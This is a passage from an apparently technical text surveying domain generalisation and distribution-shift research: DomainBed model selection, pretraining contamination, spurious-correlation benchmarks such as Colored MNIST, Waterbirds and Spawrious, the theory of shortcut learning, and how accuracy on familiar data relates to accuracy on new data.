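If a dataset covers several domains, such as hospitals or styles of picture, researchers can train on all but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. Training on several domains to do well on an unseen one is called domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed for it called DomainBed, with seven image datasets. One of them, Terra Incognita, has 24,788 camera-trap pictures from four of the locations that Beery and colleagues studied.

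In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how much leaving a location out of training lowers accuracy. ERM models trained on three locations averaged 39.0% accuracy on the fourth. A model trained on 80% of the pictures from all four locations scored 92.4% on the rest. The second figure may be inflated, because a random split can put frames from one burst into both training and test data.

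### Choosing settings without the target labels

Every training method has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Developers usually try several settings and keep the model that scores best on a validation set. If they use target labels for this, they rely on answers that were supposed to be hidden, and that someone applying a model to unlabelled inputs wouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a domain generalisation method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

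DomainBed includes three such rules. Suppose a dataset has four domains and the fourth is the test domain.

- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each of the three training domains and pools these examples. The experimenter sees nothing from the test domain, and assumes that settings that work on familiar domains will also work on a new one.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains three models for each setting, each on two of the training domains, and tests each on the remaining training domain. The experimenter picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all three. This rehearses the shift without using the test domain, but it assumes that all the domains come from one wider population.
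- Test-domain validation, also called the oracle, uses labelled examples from the test domain. DomainBed limits the experimenter to 20 looks, one per setting, and doesn't allow them to choose when training stops. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, but it can indicate how much room there is for improvement.

They compared ERM with eight specialised methods under all three rules. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, then the results on one of them, Colored MNIST. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a specialised method, looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training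 domain.

| Selection rule | ERM, average | Best method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points when the experimenter could use target labels to choose settings, but the advantage disappeared under training-domain validation. A paper that reported only the first result would have made IRM look like a solution, although nobody could have found the right settings without target labels.

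ERM also beat the best previously published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They suspected that ERM did better because they used a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and recolouring, and said that competing methods might improve with the same techniques. The result is therefore mainly evidence that earlier papers had compared new methods with weak baselines.

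*WILDS* reached a similar result with a different selection rule. It chose settings using a separate validation set with its own shift, such as photographs from a third group of cameras. At the new hospital, three specialised methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, below ERM's 70.3%. The exception was a subpopulation shift in online comments, where giving more weight to the group with the lowest accuracy raised that accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

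### Later comparisons with ERM

Most comparisons since then have found small or unreliable gains. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative training objective significantly outperformed ERM. In one of its two test settings, several did significantly worse.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits their sentiment task, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not their motor-fault task, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, behind ERM, so someone with a new task would have had little basis for choosing a method.

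Published gains can also shrink when one team reruns all the methods being compared. IB-ERM, which adds a penalty to ERM to limit how much information the features carry, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, about ten points above a standard published figure for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun of both methods in which IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM scored 49.0%.

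Changing the network can affect scores as much as changing the training method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM with ResNet-50 at 59.8% on average over four DomainBed datasets. SAGM, a specialised method, raised this to 61.9%, and so did ERM with DeiT-S. However, DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50 on Terra Incognita, with 42.0% compared with 47.2%.

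Large pretrained models have made a bigger difference. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports average accuracies as high as 98.6% on PACS. Teterwak and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions from the web. It scored 97.0% on PACS without training on that dataset, by comparing each image with the class names. Fine-tuning it with ERM on three of the four styles lowered its accuracy on the unseen style to 85.2%.

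Across five datasets, OpenCLIP averaged 71.5% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after fine-tuning with ERM. CLIPood, a method that keeps the fine-tuned model close to its pretrained state, averaged 78.1%. Its advantage over ERM is much larger than any in the 2020 study. Part of this advantage could come from hyperparameter choices, since Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of DomainBed's search.

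### When pretraining already includes the new domain

Holding out sketches is a good test of a model that has seen only photographs, but a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly seen sketches, even if the benchmark holds them out. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by training CLIP models from scratch on data without sketches.

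LAION-Natural contains 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition contains 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Both were drawn from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, which was reduced to about 200 million by removing near-duplicates. Of these, 19,000 were labelled by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and the labels were used to train and check automatic classifiers. The classifiers were set strictly, so that 98% of the images they assigned to a domain in a validation set belonged there. The remaining images, well over half of the total, were left out, and the standard test sets were cleaned in the same way.

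The table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets for models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stayed about the same. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on random web images. This ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets, which they did not test. Even the 17.8% may be slightly too high, because a classifier with 98% precision could have let through about a million images that didn't belong.

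Removing copies of test images from the training data can leave other images in the same style. An earlier dataset from the same group excluded images that closely resembled those in the test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Testing a model on an unseen style requires removing the whole style from the training data, which is impractical for most people who use pretrained models.

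Teterwak and colleagues tried to separate what OpenCLIP had learned well from what it had not, without retraining it. For each test image, they computed the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the image and of its correct label, written as a caption such as "A photo of a dog". They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contained the label as text. They then split the rest at 0.21 and tested fine-tuned models on each part. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-aligned images and 57.1% on the poorly aligned ones, while ERM scored 71.1% and 47.0%.

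A high score on the full benchmark can therefore hide poor results on images that pretraining had not taught the model to recognise. But poorly aligned images are not necessarily unfamiliar, and many seem to be harder. Even a model trained on all the domains fell from 91.0% to 75.8% between the two parts, a drop more than half as large as CLIPood's. The alignment score also uses the correct label, so it partly measures whether the pretrained model already gets the answer right. The LAION-Natural experiment is stronger evidence about contamination because it changed the training data directly.

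Another response is to invent distortions that are rare even on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Their benchmark has over 130,000 images with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best people. They made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or one of the models could only guess, so low scores partly reflect how hard the images are. The images are also less relevant to someone checking a model after their hospital has bought a new scanner.

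### How far a good result extends

A good benchmark result is evidence only about shifts like those in the benchmark. ImageNet-C changes the images but keeps the labels and the mix of classes the same. An accuracy-estimation method that assumes covariate shift could therefore do well on it and still fail under label shift. Waterbirds changes the background behind birds, so it tests for one spurious correlation and may miss others.

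The number of test domains also limits what can be concluded. Suppose a fixed model is tested at n hospitals drawn independently from some population. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average accuracy is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the population average with 95% probability. That margin is about 14 points for 100 hospitals and 43 points for ten. It is wider than necessary if accuracy varies little between hospitals, but testing at one hospital provides no information about that variation. Camelyon17 tests on a single new hospital, so its many tissue images give a precise estimate of accuracy there but very little information about accuracy at other hospitals.

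Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that every domain generalisation method makes an untestable assumption about what stays the same across domains. If a tumour detector works well at 100 hospitals that use two makes of scanner, its developers can reasonably expect it to work at most other hospitals with those scanners, but they would have no comparable evidence that it works with a third make.

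## Tests for correlations that hold in training and then break

Data from a new hospital or camera can differ from the training data in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. Researchers who suspect a particular spurious correlation can test for it. They choose a label and a second attribute, such as the background of a picture, and build training data in which the two usually go together. They also build test data in which the link is weaker, absent or reversed, and keep everything else as similar as they can. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on the attribute.

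The standard example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by relying on the landscape, then fail on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) suggests comparing training domains to find such shortcuts. If 80% of cow photographs from one country show pasture and 90% from another do, the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason not to trust it.

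### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small version of this problem, called Colored MNIST, from the MNIST images. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with 25% probability. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

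| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Read the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Predicting the label from colour alone is 85% accurate across the two training domains combined. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes it easy to check whether using both would be more accurate. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of training images. Colour is right in 21.25% of all training images (0.25 × 0.85) and shape in 11.25% (0.75 × 0.15). The most accurate rule in training is therefore to follow the colour and ignore the shape.

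A network trained with ERM scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. Both figures are a little higher than following the colour rule alone would give, probably because the network memorised some training images and used shape to some extent. An ERM network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation scored 66.9%, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later found that its advantage on this dataset disappeared when they chose settings without test-domain labels.

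As in the clinic example, unlabelled inputs can't show whether the colour rule still works. Shape and colour agree in 67.5% of training images and only 30% of test images, but they would also agree in 30% if colour had stayed 85% reliable and shape had dropped to 21%. The colour rule would then score 85% instead of 10%. Importance weighting would estimate its accuracy at 74%, because it wrongly assumes covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) notes that p(y∣x) changes between domains in datasets built this way, and offers a variant in which it stays fixed.

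### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

The label noise in Colored MNIST makes the shortcut more accurate than the shape during training. In many real tasks, however, the object itself determines the label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a dataset, Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labelled as a waterbird or a landbird, and about 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, water or land. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images for each combination of bird type and background.

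| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour (blond or dark), and the attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Their third dataset was MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs of the kind Michel discussed. Its attribute is whether negation words are present.

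Each combination of label and attribute is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min_g P(f(x) = y ∣ group g)

Under subpopulation shift, accuracy on the target is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst of them.

Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM until they fitted the training data almost perfectly.

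| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they are close to what an ordinary held-out test would give. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those data, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, so checking it group by group would not have revealed the problem either.

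Average accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between models. Stopping the Waterbirds training after one pass through the data gave an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A strong penalty on large weights gave an average of 95.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%. The three averages differ by less than four points, but the worst-group accuracies differ by more than 50. Many label-free estimates of accuracy also fail on Waterbirds and CelebA.

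Worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy only if the makeup of each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the training methods it compared, and one method that did very well on the original test set lost about 35%. The training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a model sees few examples of any one species in that setting.

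### Spawrious

Waterbirds has only two classes, and more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty. Its benchmark has 152,064 images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, with equal numbers of each breed. The authors generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and used a captioning model to filter out pictures without a recognisable dog.

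In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background. In the easiest test, 97% of bulldogs in one training domain and 87% in the other are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. Labradors appear on dirt in the same proportions. Every test bulldog is on dirt and every test Labrador is in a desert, so a model that relies on the background will confuse the two.

The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In one test, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt and in the jungle during training, while Labradors and corgis appear only on snow and on beaches. The test data swap the two pairs of backgrounds. The background identifies the pair but not the breed, so a model that used only the background would score 50% on the pooled training data. A model could score 100% by using the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within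 it, but it would get every test image wrong. No training image shows a breed from one pair on a background linked to the other, which makes this a complete spurious correlation.

ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 98–99% on held-out images from the training domains, but averaged 70.2% over the six tests. Its lowest score was 53.1%, on a many-to-many test where guessing would give 25%. It often mistook a dog for a breed that had appeared on the same background in training. In the hardest one-to-one test, its most common error was to label dachshunds on snow as Labradors, the breed shown on snow in training.

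CORAL, a method that makes the average and spread of a network's features similar across domains, averaged 77.5%. Its advantage over ERM was much larger than any average gain in DomainBed, and Lynch and colleagues chose settings without using the test domain. But they used ERM's performance to decide which combinations of breed and background counted as hard, which may exaggerate ERM's disadvantage. Another method, MMD-AAE, had the best average with the smaller ResNet-18 but did no better than ERM with ResNet-50.

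### Why training favours the shortcut

ERM's reliance on colour in Colored MNIST is easy to explain, but its reliance on the background in Waterbirds is harder to explain because a model could classify every image correctly from the bird alone. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this problem with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

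Let the label y be +1 or −1. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights w for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every training example. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method for adjusting a model's weights, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate.

Suppose each input has a core feature c, whose sign always matches the label, and a shortcut s, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label in most training examples. If c is exactly +1 or −1, the smallest weights are 1 for c and 0 for s, so the classifier ignores the shortcut. But real data contain hard examples, and a large group probably contains harder ones than a small group. Say that yc is as low as 0.25 in the majority group, where the shortcut works, and never below 1 in the minority group, where it fails. The weights then have to satisfy

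0.25w_c + w_s ≥ 1 in the majority group
w_c − w_s ≥ 1 in the minority group

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_c = 4. When both features are allowed, the smallest weights are w_c = 1.6 and w_s = 0.6, with a combined length of 1.7. The classifier with these weights gets every training example right, but it gets a new example with yc = 0.25 and a misleading shortcut wrong, because the score is 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

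Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the length of the smallest core-feature weights that fit the minority group, divided by the length of those that fit all the training data. In their simplified setting, they prove that the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. A stronger spurious correlation leaves a smaller minority group, which lowers r. If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. They assume that fitting larger datasets requires larger weights, which they observed with digits and photographs but did not explain.

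Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent can take a very long time to stop using the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label in a share p of the training examples, the first steps raise its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Its influence relative to the core feature then shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. In experiments, neural networks relied more on the shortcut after the majority examples were copied until they outnumbered the minority ones ten to one, even though the copies add no new points to fit and so don't change the geometry.

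Another explanation is that neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one experiment, they made images with a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. One network scored 95.4% using the vehicles alone, but all four kinds of network trained on the stacked images relied entirely on the digits. Randomising the vehicles had no effect, while randomising the digits reduced the networks to guessing.

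Networks sometimes relied on the simpler feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues made synthetic data with one simple feature that predicted 95% of labels and several complex features that each predicted all of them. The networks' accuracy on test data was about 95%, but it fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

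*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also used stacked digits and photographs, and found that longer training did not remove the problem. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies relied on semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define in them. It is much less clear which feature of an ordinary photograph is simplest, so these experiments are better at explaining a known shortcut than at predicting a new one.

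Wrong training labels reduce the core feature's advantage over a shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse linear models with enough parameters to memorise any example that their chosen feature gets wrong. Suppose the shortcut matches the true label in a share γ of n training examples, and a share η of the labels are wrong. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples than one that uses the core feature. With γ at 95%, this difference is 5% of the data if all the labels are right and 2.5% if a quarter are wrong. With wrong labels, a smaller advantage in simplicity is therefore enough for the shortcut model to have the smaller weights.

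### Naming the attribute and labelling the groups

These tests all require someone to suspect a particular attribute. Testing for many attributes at once quickly becomes impractical because each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so two classes and five attributes make 64 groups.

Measuring worst-group accuracy takes labelled examples from every group, including the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues could put equal numbers of waterbirds on land and water in their validation and test sets because they made the images themselves. If they had kept the training proportions, a validation set a quarter of the size of the training set would have had 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would have changed that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. Unlabelled inputs make the measurement harder because, although it may be easy to see whether a bird is on land, working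 out its group also requires its label.

The attribute used to define groups doesn't have to be exactly right to help train a better model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, and needs group labels for the training data. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 37.8% for ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, group DRO still reached 78.9%. However, they knew that lipstick was closely related to gender, and they needed the original groups to measure this accuracy.

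### A shortcut added to hospital records

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds are artificial, and they may overstate how much specialised training methods help in practice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with seven alternatives on intensive-care records and chest X-rays. For the records, the models used the first 48 hours of a patient's stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers trained these models on patients from three US regions and tested them on patients from a fourth, the South.

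On the original records, ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, so it gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived about 88% of the time. A model trained on data from the South did no better, which suggests that the change of region was harmless. ERM did less well at detecting pneumonia on X-rays from a new hospital, where it scored 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on that hospital's images. CORAL scored 0.756, but it did slightly worse than ERM when the task covered eight diagnoses, and no method was consistently better.

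The researchers then added a shortcut to the intensive-care records, a copy of the label with some values flipped. The share of flipped values differed by ten percentage points from one training region to the next and was 90% in the South. The table gives AUROC in the South for models with settings chosen on the training regions.

| Average share flipped in training | ERM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
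| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The alternatives clearly helped only when the shortcut was almost a copy of the label during training. Even then, the best of them scored below the 0.5 that guessing gives. At 30%, the gain was about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

Choosing settings differently helped much more. Zhang and colleagues made the shortcut uninformative in a fifth group of patients, who had no recorded region. Using this group to choose settings raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678 in the most extreme case, and the best alternative reached 0.733. This requires labelled data from a domain where the shortcut has already weakened, which a hospital may not have.

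A more realistic test used gender as the shortcut. The researchers removed patients from the data so that, for example, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women in the Midwest had died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. With settings chosen on the training regions, ERM scored 0.652 with gender as an input and 0.766 without it. None of the alternatives improved on either score by more than 0.02. Leaving out gender helped far more than changing the training method, although the model still did worse than on the original records.

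Qiao and Low also found no clear advantage for specialised methods on real datasets, even after adding label noise. They suspect that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in synthetic tests.

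## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

Qiao and Low suspect that spurious correlations do less harm in practice than in synthetic tests. Studies that compare many models give this some support. On many datasets, the models with the highest accuracy on held-out source data (in-distribution, or ID, accuracy) also have the highest accuracy on target data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, accuracy). If harmful shortcuts were common, many of the models with the highest ID accuracy would be exploiting them and would do badly after a shift. Someone whose target data is unlabelled can measure only ID accuracy, so it would be very useful if it reliably predicted OOD accuracy.

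### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on one (the source), measured every model's accuracy on held-out source examples and on labelled examples from the other (the target), and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

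Accuracy can't go above 100%, so raw accuracies can follow a straight line only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. They then fitted a line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

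Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the offset is 0. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy then has 75.8% OOD accuracy, and a model with 97.7% has 91.9%. The better model stays ahead, and anyone who knew the line could predict both losses.

The table shows some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

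| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the data collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
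| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The fits are close in every row but the last. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it only along the line. Older theory used a measure of distance between the distributions to limit the gap between the two accuracies, but it would have allowed the points to scatter widely within that limit. However, a high R² is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, and it doesn't guarantee that the line can predict which of two good models will do better on new data when their ID accuracies differ by half a point.

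Fitting the line takes target labels for at least some models. Without any, a developer can use the line only to rank models, and only by assuming that it exists. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line if similar shifts have shown one. (A later method, agreement on the line, replaces the labels with the rate at which models agree with each other.)

### Why the points can form a line

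Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line can be derived. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and the inputs with label y form a round, bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, with centre yμ and spread σ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

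Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is the scatter around it, which depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the scatter is small. With β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, it is at most 0.14 with 95% probability in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.004 in 100,000.

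This derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the classifier has learned. That may be plausible when someone repeats a data collection and small details change, but not when a spurious correlation breaks, because the shift then changes the same shortcut feature that the classifier has learned to use.

The model also assumes that the target cloud has the same shape as the source cloud, up to scaling. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise, which changes the cloud's shape, and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images, so that it varied most where the images did.

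### Shifts without a line

Gaussian noise was one of several exceptions in the original study. The most serious was Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in which models are tested on images from a new hospital. Models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong random changes to the training images reduced it only partly. The pattern was also less regular on a version of iWildCam that split the training and test data differently.

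Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2 and for satellite images, but formed a separate line on iWildCam. ImageNet networks that classified the CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning also fell off the usual line. Their OOD accuracy was closer to their ID accuracy, though still below it. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the source data and part from the new images being harder.

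### From a correlation to general advice

Many researchers concluded that developers should concentrate on in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In a large 2022 study of fine-tuned image models, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found a clear linear relationship between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on only some datasets, but saw no case in which more accurate models relied on spurious features that failed to generalise. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Wenzel study's advice to people who want robust models: "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". Others took the linear relationship as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen, who has led two critical studies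 of the idea, says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in deployment.

Miller and colleagues had argued more cautiously that researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy. Under some distribution shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are not linearly related. Where they are, better pretraining data might still raise a model's out-of-distribution accuracy above what the linear trend predicts.

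On Colored MNIST, higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can come with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Predicting from colour gives 85% ID accuracy and 10% OOD accuracy, while predicting from shape gives 75% on both. Suppose a model uses colour on a randomly chosen share c of the images and shape on the rest. Its ID accuracy is 75 + 10c percent and its OOD accuracy is 75 − 65c percent, so raising c enough to gain one point of ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy by 6.5 points. But if a group of models all use only shape, and differ in how well they recognise it, their ID and OOD accuracies rise together. The correlation therefore depends on how the compared models differ, as well as on the two datasets.

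### Inverse correlations in real datasets

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared the wrong sets of models. They started with ten copies of an image network that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 models trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For nearly all of the ten networks, when they compared models retrained for different lengths of time, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

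The ERM models differed little in ID accuracy, so some of these patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. To get a wider range, the researchers also trained last layers in sets of 24, using the loss

L = L_classification + λ L_diversity

The second term adds up, over all pairs of classifiers in a set, how closely their gradients with respect to the input features line up. Minimising it pushes the classifiers to respond to different features. The falling pattern was obvious in the resulting 24,000 models, some of which had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than the ERM models. In several networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

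Teney and colleagues then hid the pattern again by keeping only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The models formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset.

They also found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, using ERM and several well-known training methods without the diversity loss. On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, whose data shifts over time, the training pass with the best ID accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy, both within a single run and across methods.

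If this is common, it weakens many benchmark results, including some described earlier. Training-domain validation in DomainBed discards any model that gave up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on Spawrious. Teney and colleagues object that the models had been tuned for ID accuracy, so the experiment covered only a small part of the possible range and could not have found a correlation.

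The evidence doesn't establish how common inverse correlations are, and Teney and colleagues say this is difficult to estimate. The clearest pattern on Camelyon17 comes from linear classifiers that the researchers deliberately trained to differ from one another, which few people would deploy. Methods that build in extra knowledge about the task have beaten both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit. But a few clear cases show that a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on one dataset doesn't guarantee one on another. Without target labels, a developer also can't directly see where OOD accuracy starts to fall.

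### Noisy labels and memorisation

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of conditions under which models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on new data. They combined a spurious correlation with wrong training labels and trained models until the models fitted every label, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation, and large networks can often do it.

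In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to zero training error on a version of Colored MNIST, varying the share of wrong labels. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

They repeated the experiment with satellite images, using a version of FMoW in which the region was linked to the label, and trained more than 400 networks.

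| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
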